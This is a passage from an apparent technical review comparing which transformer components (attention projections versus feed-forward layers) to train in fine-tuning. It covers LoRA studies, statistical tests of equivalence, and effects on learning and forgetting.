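The STEM results fit the small model well. In the small model, value-only training worsens zero-shot predictions on tasks other than θ₀, but examples correct them because the comparison in Q is intact. Similarly, the value-only Qwen model lost 5.5 points on STEM without examples and recovered almost all of them with seven examples. Examples did not help the model with all three projections trained, whose STEM accuracy fell further. Training with the few-shot loss also lowered the few-shot score on STEM, as the theory predicts.

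The humanities results fit the theory less well. It predicts that a value-only model should still do better with many examples than with none. In Qwen, the examples lowered the value-only model's humanities accuracy from 70.2% to 67.8%, whereas they had raised the base model's accuracy by 6.5 points. Value-only training weakened few-shot performance less than training the wider slice did, but still weakened it. Training only queries or only keys lost even less with seven examples, though the zero-shot gains were also less than half as large. Training Q alone cannot produce any zero-shot gain in the small model, but real models have many layers, and their value projections already carry useful information that a change in attention can bring out.

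The differences are also small in absolute terms. If the four subject areas make up equal shares of the test, the two models are about four questions apart on humanities with seven examples, and about twelve apart on STEM. Lee and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times, which measures the randomness in generating answers but not how much the scores would change with other questions or another training run.

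Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct may have seen material like MMLU before, so the researchers also built a task that was probably new to it. The model had to say whether a question had 0 to 9, 10 to 19, 20 to 29, or at least 30 words. Without examples, the base model was right 26.7% of the time, about the same as guessing. After zero-shot fine-tuning on the task, accuracy with seven examples was 47.8% for the value-only model and 46.6% for the model with the wider slice. They consider the 1.2-point gap between the two too small to be conclusive.

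In a conference poster on the work, Lee and colleagues recommend value-only training for preserving general in-context learning. The theorem supports this for one linear layer, with no softmax and no feed-forward layer, where the pretrained Q is exactly the one required for few-shot prompts. The evidence from language models comes from a single model, and no run trained its feed-forward layers.

### A task that changes what the heads read

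In the regression model, the pretrained attention pattern is worth keeping. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026) studies a small model in which fine-tuning changes the attention pattern but leaves the stored facts where they are. In its task, a model given "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," should continue with "Greece". The model has to infer from the examples that the prompt is about countries, then recall a fact from pretraining that is missing from the prompt.

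They pretrained models on artificial texts about 256 subjects with eight kinds of facts each. In the version they analysed mathematically, the model has one layer with attention only, and a special relation token in each text announces which kind of fact comes next. Two heads produce the answer:

- The subject head attends to the subject and lowers the scores of all facts that do not belong to it.
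- The relation head attends to the relation token and raises the scores of all facts of that kind, such as all countries.

Only the correct fact gets through both filters. The knowledge about each subject is in the subject head's output-value matrix, W_O W_V.

After pretraining, the models recalled facts well in the familiar format, but a two-layer model scored close to zero on prompts made of example pairs, which contain no cue to the kind of fact. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on such pairs for half of the subjects, and the models learned to answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning cannot have taught them the facts about the other half, so it must have given them a new way to retrieve the facts stored during pretraining.

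In the one-layer model, three of the four attention matrices have to change. The subject head's query-key matrix has to change so that the head attends to the last subject in the prompt instead of all of them. The relation head's query-key matrix has to change so that the head attends to the facts in the examples, since there is no relation token, and its output-value matrix has to link each fact to the others of its kind. A theorem shows that one or two gradient steps on these three matrices, with the subject head's output-value matrix fixed, are enough for perfect accuracy. It assumes, among other things, that there are many subjects and that every possible fact appears during fine-tuning. In trained models, the attention patterns changed as predicted, and the subject head's output still matched the formula for the old stored facts.

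The relation head's output-value matrix changes before its query-key matrix. At the start, the head writes something only when it attends to a relation token. The new prompts contain none, so its output is zero wherever it attends, and the gradient for its query-key matrix is also zero. After the first step, the output-value matrix responds to the facts in the examples. The head's output then depends on which tokens it attends to, so the second step changes the query-key matrix.

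Vasudeva and colleagues did not test value-only training, but their idealised model allows a solution without the query-key changes. With queries and keys frozen, the subject head would attend equally to all subjects in the prompt and, if the prompt is as short as the theorem requires, the relation head would attend equally to all tokens. The subject head would then favour the facts of every subject listed, including the answers Canada and Italy from the example above, which are already in the prompt. The relation head's output-value matrix could raise the scores of all countries and lower the scores of those already in the prompt by enough to cancel the subject head's contribution. Greece would then score highest, with no change to where either head attends.

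## Experiments in which the choice of slice made little difference

Since 2021, researchers have often trained different slices of one language model on the same data and found scores within a point or two of each other. Most of these researchers were looking for a slice that takes few resources to train and works well enough, which requires less evidence than showing that two slices work equally well.

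### What counts as an equal outcome

Suppose that a model with one trained slice scores 71% and a model with another scores 72%, and that each has answered its own 500 questions. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.71 × 0.29/500 + 0.72 × 0.28/500) ≈ 0.0285

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which here is about 5.6 points, so the second slice could be anywhere from 4.6 points worse than the first to 6.6 points better. Failing to find a difference in this test does not show that the slices are equal. The same is true of the 69.3% and 70.2% that Lee and colleagues measured on MMLU. Narrowing the interval to ±2 points takes about 4,000 questions per model, if the two sets of questions are independent.

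Even that would not be enough to show that the slices are equal to within 2 points, because the whole interval would have to lie between −2 and +2. With an observed gap of 1 point, it would run from −1 to +3. Narrowing it enough would take nearly 16,000 questions per model. The test is much more sensitive if both models answer the same questions, because only the questions on which they disagree then affect the difference.

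More questions only reduce the sampling error. A claim of equality also depends on how the experimenter trained the models:

- Each slice needs its own search for a good learning rate, since a shared rate may favour one of them.
- The slices should have similar numbers of trainable weights, or the experimenter should vary the size to see whether it matters.
- Each slice needs several training runs with different random seeds, since two runs of the same slice can also differ.
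- The base model must have enough room to improve. If it already scores 85% and no training gets it beyond 91%, all slices will end up close together.
- The experimenter has to choose the margin before seeing the results. Almost any two scores are equal to within some margin.

### Training one projection at a time

The LoRA paper compared different choices of attention projections to adapt in GPT-3, keeping the number of trainable weights at 18 million. Hu and colleagues adapted one kind of projection at rank 8, two kinds at rank 4, or all four at rank 2. They tested each version on WikiSQL, where the model turns a question into a database query, and on MNLI, where it judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

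| What they trained | Rank | WikiSQL | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 8 | 70.4 | 91.0 |
| Key | 8 | 70.0 | 90.8 |
| Value | 8 | 73.0 | 91.0 |
| Output | 8 | 73.2 | 91.3 |
| Query and key | 4 | 71.4 | 91.3 |
| Query and value | 4 | 73.7 | 91.3 |
| All four | 2 | 73.7 | 91.7 |

Scores on WikiSQL had a standard deviation of about 0.5 points between seeds. If each entry comes from a single run, the 95% interval on a difference is about ±1.4 points. The value and output projections, which both change what a head copies, differ by only 0.2 points, well within that interval. The query and key projections, which change where a head reads from, scored about 3 points lower. A larger adapter did not close that gap. The query projections alone reached only 70.0% at rank 64, with about 150 million trainable weights, while the query and value projections together reached 73.4% at rank 1, with fewer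 than 5 million.

On MNLI, all seven choices scored within 0.9 points of each other. Scores varied by only about 0.1 points between seeds, so some of these small gaps are probably real. Fine-tuning all 175 billion weights scored 89.5%, lower than every row in the table. Full fine-tuning can reach any set of weights that LoRA can, so its lower score must come from the training procedure, such as its settings or overfitting. That effect is larger than any difference between the slices. The table has no row for GPT-3 without fine-tuning, so it does not show how much of the task the base model could already do.

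Hu and colleagues also tested BitFit, a 2021 method that trains only a model's bias terms, which make up 14.2 million weights in GPT-3. BitFit scored 91.0% on MNLI, the same as the value projections, but 71.3% on WikiSQL, 2.5 points below full fine-tuning. Training the biases would have looked as good as training everything if they had tested only on MNLI.

Hu and colleagues reported another early comparison, taken from previous work, between training only the last two layers of GPT-2 medium (25 million of its 355 million weights) and training the whole model. The task was to write short descriptions from structured data, scored with BLEU, which counts how many word sequences a text shares with human-written texts. Training the two layers scored 68.1, and full fine-tuning scored 68.2. But LoRA scored 70.4 with only 0.35 million trainable weights. The full fine-tuning run had therefore not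 reached the best score it could have, so matching it is weak evidence that the last two layers can learn as much as the whole model.

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison of projections with RoBERTa-base and Llama-3.1-8B. They used LoRA at several ranks and averaged the results over three seeds. The table gives their accuracies at rank 8 on MNLI and on QQP, where the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing.

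| What they trained | RoBERTa, MNLI | RoBERTa, QQP | Llama, MNLI | Llama, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 74.9 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 86.4 |
| Key | 73.3 | 80.6 | 66.0 | 84.5 |
| Value | 80.9 | 82.8 | 86.2 | 86.5 |
| Query and key | 77.8 | 82.3 | 81.4 | 86.6 |
| Query and value | 82.0 | 84.0 | 87.1 | 87.4 |
| Query, key and value | 82.7 | 84.4 | 87.1 | 87.4 |

In Llama, query-only and value-only training differ by only 0.1 points on QQP but by 6 points on MNLI, so how much the choice of slice matters can depend on the task. Adapter size does not explain the MNLI gap. The value adapters have only 1.3 million weights, compared with 2.1 million for the query adapters, because Llama's query heads share values.

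### Why key-only training failed on MNLI

The gap was much wider in an experiment with a larger RoBERTa model. Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos (2026), in *FedLoVA*, trained RoBERTa-large with rank-8 adapters on one kind of projection at a time, using three seeds. On SST-2, the film-review task, query-only training reached 94.5% and key-only training 91.1%. On a version of MNLI whose test sentences come from different kinds of text than the training data, query-only training reached 84.9% and key-only training 41.8%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

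Key-only training brought the smaller RoBERTa-base to 73% on MNLI in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, so the key projections can probably learn this task. The training procedure is a more likely cause of the poor key-only result. In their main experiments, Khazaei and colleagues used plain stochastic gradient descent, which, unlike Adam, does not enlarge the steps of weights with small gradients. The keys also learned more slowly than the other two projections. If the key-only run used the same algorithm, it may have made little progress by the time training stopped.

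The length of training also affects how the other projections compare. Khazaei and colleagues found that value-only training needed 3.3 times fewer rounds than query-only training on SST-2, and 2.4 times fewer on MNLI, to reach 95% of query-only training's final accuracy. The gap between the two would therefore be larger if both runs were stopped early than if they were left to finish. Value-only training was also faster in BERT, and in Llama 2-7B trained on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

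One proposed explanation is that an attention layer's output is linear in W_V, so with an ordinary loss function the loss surface cannot curve downwards along W_V. The softmax allows downward curvature along W_Q, and gradient descent is slower in regions that curve this way. This argument holds for a single attention layer, but in a deeper model, updating W_V also changes the attention in later layers.

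Before training, RoBERTa performs at about the level of guessing on all of these classification tasks, because the pretrained model has no output layer for labels such as "contradiction". High scores after training can still hide differences. At rank 8, the six choices that Yao and colleagues tested on SST-2 with RoBERTa-base all scored between 90.6% and 92.2%. The usual public test set for SST-2 has 872 reviews, which gives an interval of about ±2.5 points for the difference between two models tested on separate samples of that size. On SST-2, even key-only training appears to do almost as well as training all three projections.

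### Adding more projections

Many users of LoRA train the query and value projections and leave the keys frozen. Results from Yao and colleagues give this practice some support. In Llama, training the keys as well left the results unchanged to three decimal places, on both tasks and at both ranks. In RoBERTa-base, it raised accuracy on MNLI by 0.4 to 0.8 points, depending on the rank. Each average covers three seeds, but the published comparison doesn't report the spread between them or set a margin in advance for treating results as equivalent. It therefore fails to find a difference in Llama and suggests a small one in RoBERTa.

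The choice of slice also made little difference in other models. In GPT-3, with the total number of trainable weights held fixed, training all four projections instead of two made no difference on WikiSQL and added 0.4 points on MNLI. In RoBERTa-large, Khazaei and colleagues found that training the keys as well as the queries and values gave a marginal gain on MNLI and none on SST-2. They also found that learning was about as fast with keys and values as with queries and values, even though it was much slower with keys alone than with queries alone.

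Yao and colleagues back the choice of two projections with a generalisation bound, which limits how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. Bounds of this type usually have the form

gap ≤ √(2R²I/N)

Here N is the number of training examples, R describes how widely the loss varies, and I is the amount of information that the trained weights carry about the training data. This information cannot exceed the number of bits needed to store the trained weights. If training changes two matrices instead of three of the same size, this limit on I falls by a third, and the bound is multiplied by √(2/3), a decrease of about 18%.

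The bound only weakly supports choosing the query and value projections in particular. It depends only on how many weights training changes, so in RoBERTa it is the same for queries with keys as for queries with values, even though the two pairs' MNLI scores differ by 4 points. The bound is also too loose to limit anything in practice. A model's error rate cannot rise by more than 1, but for rank-8 adapters on RoBERTa-base, stored at 16 bits per weight and trained on MNLI's 393,000 examples, the bound is about 2.0 for two projections and 2.5 for three.

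Yao and colleagues advise training W_V at a higher learning rate, based on a second theorem about very wide networks. They suggest that faster learning in W_V may also help the other two matrices start learning sooner. If so, results from runs that use one learning rate for all matrices may understate how well training several projections together can work.

### Sharing only the value projections

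Khazaei and colleagues' main experiment used federated learning, in which several participants train copies of a model on their own data and regularly send their updates to a server. The server averages the updates and sends the result back. All participants trained both query and value adapters, but they shared only the value adapters in one version, only the query adapters in another, and both in a third.

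Over five classification tests with RoBERTa-large, average accuracy was 88.1% when participants shared only the value adapters, 87.7% when they shared both the value and query adapters, and 86.9% when they shared only the query adapters. On single tasks, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from about 0.3 to 1.7 points. On SST-2, sharing only the value adapters scored 0.3 points higher than sharing both, which is well within the variation between runs. Any loss from sharing only half of the adapters must be small, though these averages don't establish a specific limit on its size.

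With Llama 3-8B on GSM8K, sharing only the queries scored 38.7%, compared with 45.8% for sharing the values. The gap was smaller on the classification tasks, and part of it may come from the choice of learning rates. Khazaei and colleagues tried five rates for each method and kept the best, but query sharing always did best at the lowest of the five, so an even lower rate might have raised its score.

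### Attention against feed-forward layers

Khazaei and colleagues also trained RoBERTa-large's feed-forward layers alone. They report that this gave slightly better final accuracy than training any single attention projection, but the model learned more slowly and had six times as many trainable weights (2.36 million compared with 0.39 million).

The number of weights also suggests that the "feed-forward" run may have trained part of the attention layers. Rank-8 adapters on the two feed-forward matrices in each of RoBERTa-large's 24 layers have 1.97 million weights. Adding adapters to the attention output projections brings the total to exactly 2.36 million. In the most widely used software for RoBERTa, the names of the attention output projection and the second feed-forward matrix both end in "output.dense", so a setup that selects matrices by that ending picks up both.

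Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, compared five slices in image classifiers using task arithmetic, which combines skills by adding up weight changes. They fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP model separately on eight image sets, such as cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They then added all eight weight changes, scaled by a common factor, to the base model and tested the merged model on all eight tasks.

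They report the merged model's accuracy and its accuracy relative to the eight separate models. Dividing the first by the second gives the separate models' accuracy only roughly, because the relative score is an average of eight ratios. The table shows the results for the largest of their three models, which scored 64.5% before training.

| What they trained | Merged accuracy | Relative to separate models | Separate accuracy (estimate) |
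|---|---|---|---|
| Attention and feed-forward | 85.4 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| All four attention projections | 87.1 | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Query, key and value | 85.0 | 91.7 | 92.8 |
| Query and value | 84.4 | 91.1 | 92.6 |
| Feed-forward only | 82.0 | 87.8 | 93.4 |

By the estimates in the last column, the five slices learned the separate tasks about equally well, with feed-forward training slightly ahead of attention-only training. The same holds for the two smaller models. The feed-forward changes seem to have fallen behind only when Liu and colleagues added them together. They take the merged scores as support for the view that attention layers carry most task-specific information, but a merged score also depends on how much the eight weight changes interfere with each other.

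The base model had plenty of room to improve, so an easy starting point does not explain why the estimated separate scores are close, although accuracies of about 93% leave limited room at the top. The study does not report the spread between seeds for these runs, but LoRA on all four attention projections appears in both the main results and the comparison of slices, which gives an idea of the noise. Its two merged scores differ by 0.1 points in two of the models and by 0.8 in the third. Query-and-value training and training with the keys added differ by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and which one does better depends on the model, so these results do not show that either is better overall. The gap of about 5 points between attention-only and feed-forward-only training after merging appears in all three models and is much larger than the noise.

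### Attention-only and all-layer adapters on mathematics

One small language-model study, *Is Attention Enough?*, did set a margin in advance. It compares LoRA on the four attention projections in each block of Qwen3-8B with LoRA on all seven of the block's matrices. The training data had about 25,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems, roughly half of them based on GSM8K's training problems. Both versions used rank 8 and three seeds, and were tested on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions. Before the main runs, the experimenter tried three learning rates for each version on a small part of the data, and the same rate worked best for both.

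The base model scored 84.5%. Attention-only training raised this to 90.55% on average and all-layer training to 90.09%. The experimenter had decided beforehand to call any gap below 1 point inconclusive, so the 0.46-point difference between the two methods counted as inconclusive.

Such a rule prevents a false claim that one model is better, but it does not establish that the two are equal. The published counts of disagreements show how close the study came to establishing that. In the first pair of runs, the attention-only model was right on 54 questions that the all-layer model got wrong, and the reverse was true of 47, a difference of 7 questions, or 0.5 points. Because both models answered the same questions, the standard error of the difference is about √(54 + 47)/1,319, or 0.76 points, and the 95% interval is ±1.5 points. If each model had answered a separate set of 1,319 questions,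 the interval would have been ±2.3 points.

Averaging the three pairs narrows the interval to somewhere between ±0.8 and ±1.4 points, depending on how often the same questions caused the disagreements. The average gap is 0.46 points, so attention-only training could still be more than 1 point better. The results do not show equality to within 1 point. They would support equality to within 2 points, but the experimenter had not chosen that margin in advance.

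The loss on held-out training problems was even closer. At the checkpoints used for the test, taken at the end of the first pass through the data, it averaged 0.33630 for attention-only training and 0.33634 for all-layer training. But by step 4,000, it had risen to 0.3387 for attention-only training and 0.3458 for all-layer training, probably because the larger adapter was overfitting. The near-tie therefore depends partly on choosing the best checkpoint for each.

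The adapters also differed in size, at 29 megabytes for attention only and 84 for all layers. Any benefit from the extra weights would have gone to the all-layer version, so this does not weaken the finding that attention-only training was enough here. But the size difference does prevent a clean comparison of attention and feed-forward layers, and no run trained the feed-forward layers alone.

The task was also easy for the base model, which could already solve more than five in six of the problems. Some of the improvement may have come from formatting. An answer counted as wrong unless the model put it in a box the scoring program could read, and the base model failed to do so 31 times. The fine-tuned models failed less often and used 29% fewer tokens. Attention-only adapters may be enough to teach a model to give shorter, properly formatted solutions to problems it can mostly solve already,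 but not to teach it mathematics it does not know.

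## Experiments in which the choice of slice mattered

Other experiments have found clear differences between slices. In some, training one slice taught the model the new task better than training another. In others, training either slice taught the task equally well, but training one of them made the model lose much more of what the base model could do.

### Attention-only and feed-forward-only adapters

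Thinking Machines Lab found that, on Llama-3.1-8B, attention-only adapters with 0.25 billion weights (rank 256) did clearly worse than feed-forward-only adapters with 0.24 billion (rank 128). Training both kinds of layer was no better than training the feed-forward layers alone.

The researchers tried a range of learning rates for every setup. In supervised training, they compared losses instead of scoring generated answers. Loss is a sensitive measure because every token contributes to it, but a difference in loss does not show how many more questions a model would get wrong.

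The result also held for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its blocks has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only eight of them. The researchers gave every expert its own adapter with an eighth of the total rank, which kept the ratio of adapter weights to original weights the same as in the other layers.

Two further experiments repeated the comparison. One used supervised training on a small subset of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning problems. The other used reinforcement learning on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the model writes its own solutions and training reinforces the correct ones. Attention-only training again did worse than feed-forward-only training, which did about as well as training both. Adapter size may have contributed to the gap in the supervised test, which used rank 256, because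 at equal rank the attention adapters for Llama-3.1-8B have only about half as many weights as the feed-forward adapters. Size should hardly matter in the reinforcement learning test, because rank-1 adapters on all layers were enough to match full fine-tuning there.

Other results mostly agree. Thinking Machines Lab notes that attention-only adapters also performed worst in the experiments behind QLoRA, a memory-saving version of LoRA. In those experiments, though, training both the attention and feed-forward layers beat training the feed-forward layers alone. In PEFT's *Method comparison*, a benchmark for Hugging Face's fine-tuning software, query and value adapters at rank 32 reached a test accuracy of 48.2%. Feed-forward adapters of the same total size, at rank 10, did better in a developer's own test.

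*Is Attention Enough?*, by contrast, found that attention-only and all-layer adapters on Qwen3-8B reached almost the same loss on mathematics problems. The different result may be due to how much the base model already knew. Thinking Machines Lab chose a Llama model for its main reinforcement learning tests because the Qwen models were pretrained on data that improved their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what further training adds.

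### Teaching new facts

Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, trained a separate adapter for each of 40 long documents (20 stories and 20 patient records) and then asked questions about the documents. The base models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote the training questions and answers from short passages of each document. The researchers scored the test answers with ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how much wording an answer shares with the reference answer. When the model could not see the document, the adapters raised the score by 0.13 to 0.21.

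Those adapters were on the feed-forward layers. Adapters on the attention layers scored 0.02 to 0.09 lower. Using both kinds together made little difference when the document was hidden, moving the feed-forward score from 0.207 to 0.208 on the stories and from 0.231 to 0.221 on the patient records. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the adapter stores facts in the feed-forward layers. But if all the adapters had the study's default rank of 16, the attention adapters for Llama had only 14 million weights, compared with 28 million for the feed-forward adapters.

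An older experiment shows how much the result can depend on the model. In *Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning*, Ge, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) used LoRA to update 1,388 facts that had changed, such as who leads a company or a government. They tested whether the model could state the new fact, both when asked directly and when they rephrased the question. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

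| What they trained | LLaMA-7B, new fact | LLaMA-7B, rephrased | Falcon-7B, new fact | Falcon-7B, rephrased | Mistral-7B, new fact | Mistral-7B, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 43.7 | 45.0 | 98.9 | 93.7 | 99.2 | 96.3 |
| Feed-forward | 98.8 | 97.0 | 98.9 | 96.0 | 99.1 | 98.0 |
| Both | 99.0 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 97.0 | 99.1 | 98.1 |

In LLaMA-7B, attention-only training failed to teach more than half of the facts, but in Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B it taught them as well as feed-forward training did. In both of those models, it scored about two points lower than feed-forward training on rephrased questions, which is probably more than chance if each fact had one rephrased question.

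The failure in LLaMA-7B looks more like a training problem than a lack of capacity. The attention adapters had 34 million weights, three quarters as many as the feed-forward adapters. Besides learning less of the new material, the attention-only model did worse on facts that had not changed, scoring 46.5 compared with 55.7 for the feed-forward model. If the attention adapters had only been too small to store the new facts, the model would more likely have kept the old ones.

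### Why attention-only training falls behind

Falcon and Mistral learned nearly all the new facts while their feed-forward weights stayed frozen. This rules out the strict view that training must change the feed-forward layers to teach new facts. Ge and colleagues favour the view that facts are stored in those layers, partly because of a second test on LLaMA-7B. They adapted three neighbouring layers at a time and asked questions that combined an updated fact with another fact. Feed-forward adapters helped more than query and value adapters.

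Size is another possible cause, because attention adapters are smaller at the same rank. *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion* (Sahoo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared slices of Qwen3-8B at equal size. The adapters teach the model to draft several tokens at once. The original model, without the adapters, then checks the draft and keeps only as much as fits its own predictions. Better adapters let the model produce more tokens per pass through the network. All the adapters in the table have about 349 million weights, and the scores are averages over 12 benchmarks.

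| What they trained | Rank | Tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 128 | 2.39 |
| All four attention projections | 364 | 2.38 |
| Output projections | 1,184 | 2.38 |
| Query and value projections | 729 | 2.26 |
| Query projections | 1,184 | 2.14 |

(The paper's text describes the fourth run as queries and keys, its table as queries and values. The two combinations have the same number of weights, so the rank does not settle the matter.)

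With size held equal, leaving out the feed-forward layers barely lowered the average score. Training all matrices did better on 10 of the 12 benchmarks, but attention-only training caught up on average, mainly because of a large lead on a single test of instruction following.

The attention adapters may also have benefited from a larger step size. Sahoo and colleagues kept LoRA's scaling factor α/r at 2 for every slice. With a fixed factor, the first change to a matrix is proportional to the rank r, because each of the r columns of B contributes to it. The attention-only run therefore started with steps 2.8 times as large as those in the run on all matrices. Larger steps would probably have helped the all-matrix run, since raising its factor from 2 to 4 increased its score to 2.46, and raising the factor to 64 gave 2.63. Tuning the step size separately for each slice might have brought back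 a gap.

Thinking Machines Lab offers an explanation based on how gradients combine. Let g_i now stand for the gradient of the log-probability of token i with respect to all the trainable weights. After a small training step on token j, the log-probability of token i changes by about

η g_i · g_j

where η is the learning rate. The dot product is a sum over all trainable weights, so it has an attention part and a feed-forward part. In Llama-3.1-8B the feed-forward layers hold about four fifths of each block's weights and would typically contribute most of the sum. Freezing them removes most of what determines how learning one token affects the prediction of others. A higher learning rate enlarges the attention part, but it cannot give that part the same pattern across pairs of tokens.

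The argument also suggests why a higher rank did not rescue the attention adapters. B starts at zero, so at first only B receives a gradient. For a matrix with inputs x_i, let d_i be the gradient with respect to its output. The matrix then contributes an amount proportional to

(d_i · d_j)(x_iᵀ AᵀA x_j)

Since A is random, AᵀA is on average a multiple of the identity matrix. The expression is then roughly proportional to (d_i · d_j)(x_i · x_j), which is what training the whole matrix would contribute. Raising the rank makes this approximation more accurate, but the adapter still learns much as the matrix it belongs to would. This reasoning covers only early training, when the weights have barely moved, and Thinking Machines Lab presents it as one possible explanation.

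The amount of new information in the training data probably matters as well. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2-7B on up to 20 billion tokens of Python code and tested it on short programming problems. Full fine-tuning eventually reached 26.3% accuracy. LoRA on all matrices at rank 256 reached 22.4%, about the same as full fine-tuning after 4 billion tokens. When the training data was a much smaller set of programming questions with answers, both methods reached about 50%, so the low rank reduced accuracy more when there was more to learn.

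A section of the same paper, republished on HackerNoon as *How Module Type and Rank Impact LoRA’s Effectiveness in Model Training*, examines the weight changes made by full fine-tuning on the code. These changes had a higher rank in the feed-forward matrices than in the attention matrices, and the rank grew with the amount of data. Large amounts of new material may therefore require complicated feed-forward changes that attention adapters cannot easily replace. This would fit the near-tie that Sahoo and colleagues found, because although they trained on billions of tokens, the adapters only had to predict what the base model would write anyway.

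However, the amount of information in the training data cannot alone explain why attention-only training also fell behind on the small reasoning dataset and in reinforcement learning, where there was much less to absorb. A model also may not learn to use all the information in a text. Zuo and colleagues trained adapters on the raw documents, which contained all the facts, instead of on questions and answers. When the document was hidden, the models did hardly better than with no adapter.

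The gradient argument is the best available explanation for the gaps on small datasets, and the need for high-rank changes may widen the gaps on large ones. Both explanations could hold whether or not facts are stored in the feed-forward layers.

### Equal recall, unequal retention

Biderman and colleagues also measured how much the models forgot, using three tests of common sense and science knowledge. A model that changes less usually forgets less, so forgetting should be compared between models that have learned the same amount. After training on programming questions, the LoRA model at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on the programming test and forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning offered the better balance between learning and forgetting, so limiting rank does not always reduce forgetting at a given level of skill.

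In *What Should We Freeze?*, Aguilar (2026) ran the corresponding comparison between slices. He taught several language models 150 invented facts, such as the founding year of a made-up organisation, by training them for 40 passes over four phrasings of each fact. Recall is the share of facts for which the model ranks the right answer above nine wrong ones of the same kind. Retention is the model's lowest accuracy across three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 0.25. Each result is an average over nine seeds.

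Qwen3-1.7B had a worst-task accuracy of 0.577 before training. Full fine-tuning raised recall to 0.988 but lowered worst-task accuracy to 0.263, close to guessing. With all attention weights frozen, recall was 0.990 and worst-task accuracy was 0.356. Given the standard errors, the difference in recall is within about one point in either direction, so the two models are equal on the target for most purposes. The difference in worst-task accuracy is more than nine points, about six times its standard error.

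The same pattern appears in other models, but the benefit of freezing attention varies.

| Model | Worst task, before | Worst task, all trained | Worst task, attention frozen | Recall, all trained | Recall, attention frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.449 | 0.356 | 0.408 | 0.988 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.642 | 0.306 | 0.338 | 0.986 | 0.983 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.577 | 0.263 | 0.356 | 0.988 | 0.990 |
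| Qwen3-4B | 0.659 | 0.252 | 0.307 | 0.948 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.716 | 0.271 | 0.402 | 0.858 | 0.992 |

The smallest model was trained at one fifth the learning rate of the others, which partly explains why it lost less. In the two largest models, full fine-tuning did worse on recall too, so the comparison is no longer between equal targets.

Freezing part of the feed-forward layers as well preserved more. When Aguilar froze a random 35.2% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B in addition to attention, worst-task accuracy rose to 0.426. When he chose the same number of weights by a score, it rose to 0.502, and recall stayed at 0.990. The score for the weight that connects input j to output u is

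π_uj = r_u² E[x_j²]

A small change δ to a weight with input x_j changes the output by δx_j, so the same change disturbs the output more when x_j is typically large. The factor r_u measures how strongly the following computation amplifies output u. Aguilar's method, Guarded Freezing, freezes the highest-scoring weights and trains only those whose changes cause the least disturbance. A score based on squared gradients did about as well, at 0.511.

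### How much of the difference comes from the slice

The learning rate had a larger effect than freezing attention. Aguilar had chosen a high rate to put retention under stress. Halving it raised the worst-task accuracy of the fully trained Qwen3-1.7B from 0.263 to 0.405, with recall still at 0.990. At that lower rate, freezing attention improved retention further, to about 0.489.

The number format also mattered. Training software often stores weights in bf16, a 16-bit format too coarse to register a very small change to a large weight. Aguilar estimates that at his learning rate, typical updates to 35.2% of the feed-forward weights in Qwen3-1.7B would be lost, and he used that figure to set how many weights to freeze. In most runs he avoided the problem by rounding up or down at random, which preserves small updates on average. With attention and the highest-scoring feed-forward weights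 frozen, Qwen2.5-1.5B retained 0.524 under random rounding and 0.625 under ordinary rounding, with the same recall of 0.989. Training all of a model's weights in ordinary bf16 may therefore leave many of them almost unchanged.

The number of trainable weights does not fully determine retention. In Qwen3-1.7B, the attention layers hold a quarter of the weights in each block. Freezing a random 70% of the feed-forward units covers more weights than freezing attention, but at the lower learning rate it gave slightly lower retention (0.480 versus 0.489).

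*GAIN* (2026) separates the effects of adapter size and placement more clearly. In its experiments, a GPT-2 model learned eight kinds of text one after another, and forgetting was the percentage increase in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. With LoRA on the output projections alone, forgetting hardly changed when the adapter was made 16 times larger. It was 12.2% at rank 1, 11.7% at rank 8 and 13.3% at rank 16. With LoRA on all four attention projections, it was 21.6% at rank 8 and 27.4% at rank 16.

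Freezing attention is not always the better choice, either. *AWARe* (Liao, Lv and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with the feed-forward layers frozen. It trained only the query, key and value projections and the component that connects the image encoder to the language model. The paper cites a finding by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that training attention causes much less forgetting than training the feed-forward layers. Within the trained matrices, it also froze the 30% of output channels that responded most strongly to sample questions.

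On a new task with questions about icons, accuracy rose from 23.2% to 86.9%, while the model kept 98.4% of its average score on four older tasks. Full fine-tuning reached 80.2% on the new task but scored close to zero on all four older ones. Liao and colleagues show that a model can learn a new task through its attention layers with little forgetting, but the extra freezing makes it hard to attribute this result to the choice of attention layers alone. Aguilar taught invented facts to text-only models, so the two studies do not directly contradict each other. Which slice causes the least forgetting when trained may depend on the task and the model.

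### Why freezing a component does not protect what it computes

A frozen matrix W computes Wx for whatever input x it receives. If training elsewhere changes the input by Δx, the output changes by WΔx. In a transformer, the input comes from the residual stream, to which every earlier layer adds. Leaving out normalisation, the feed-forward layer of block ℓ receives

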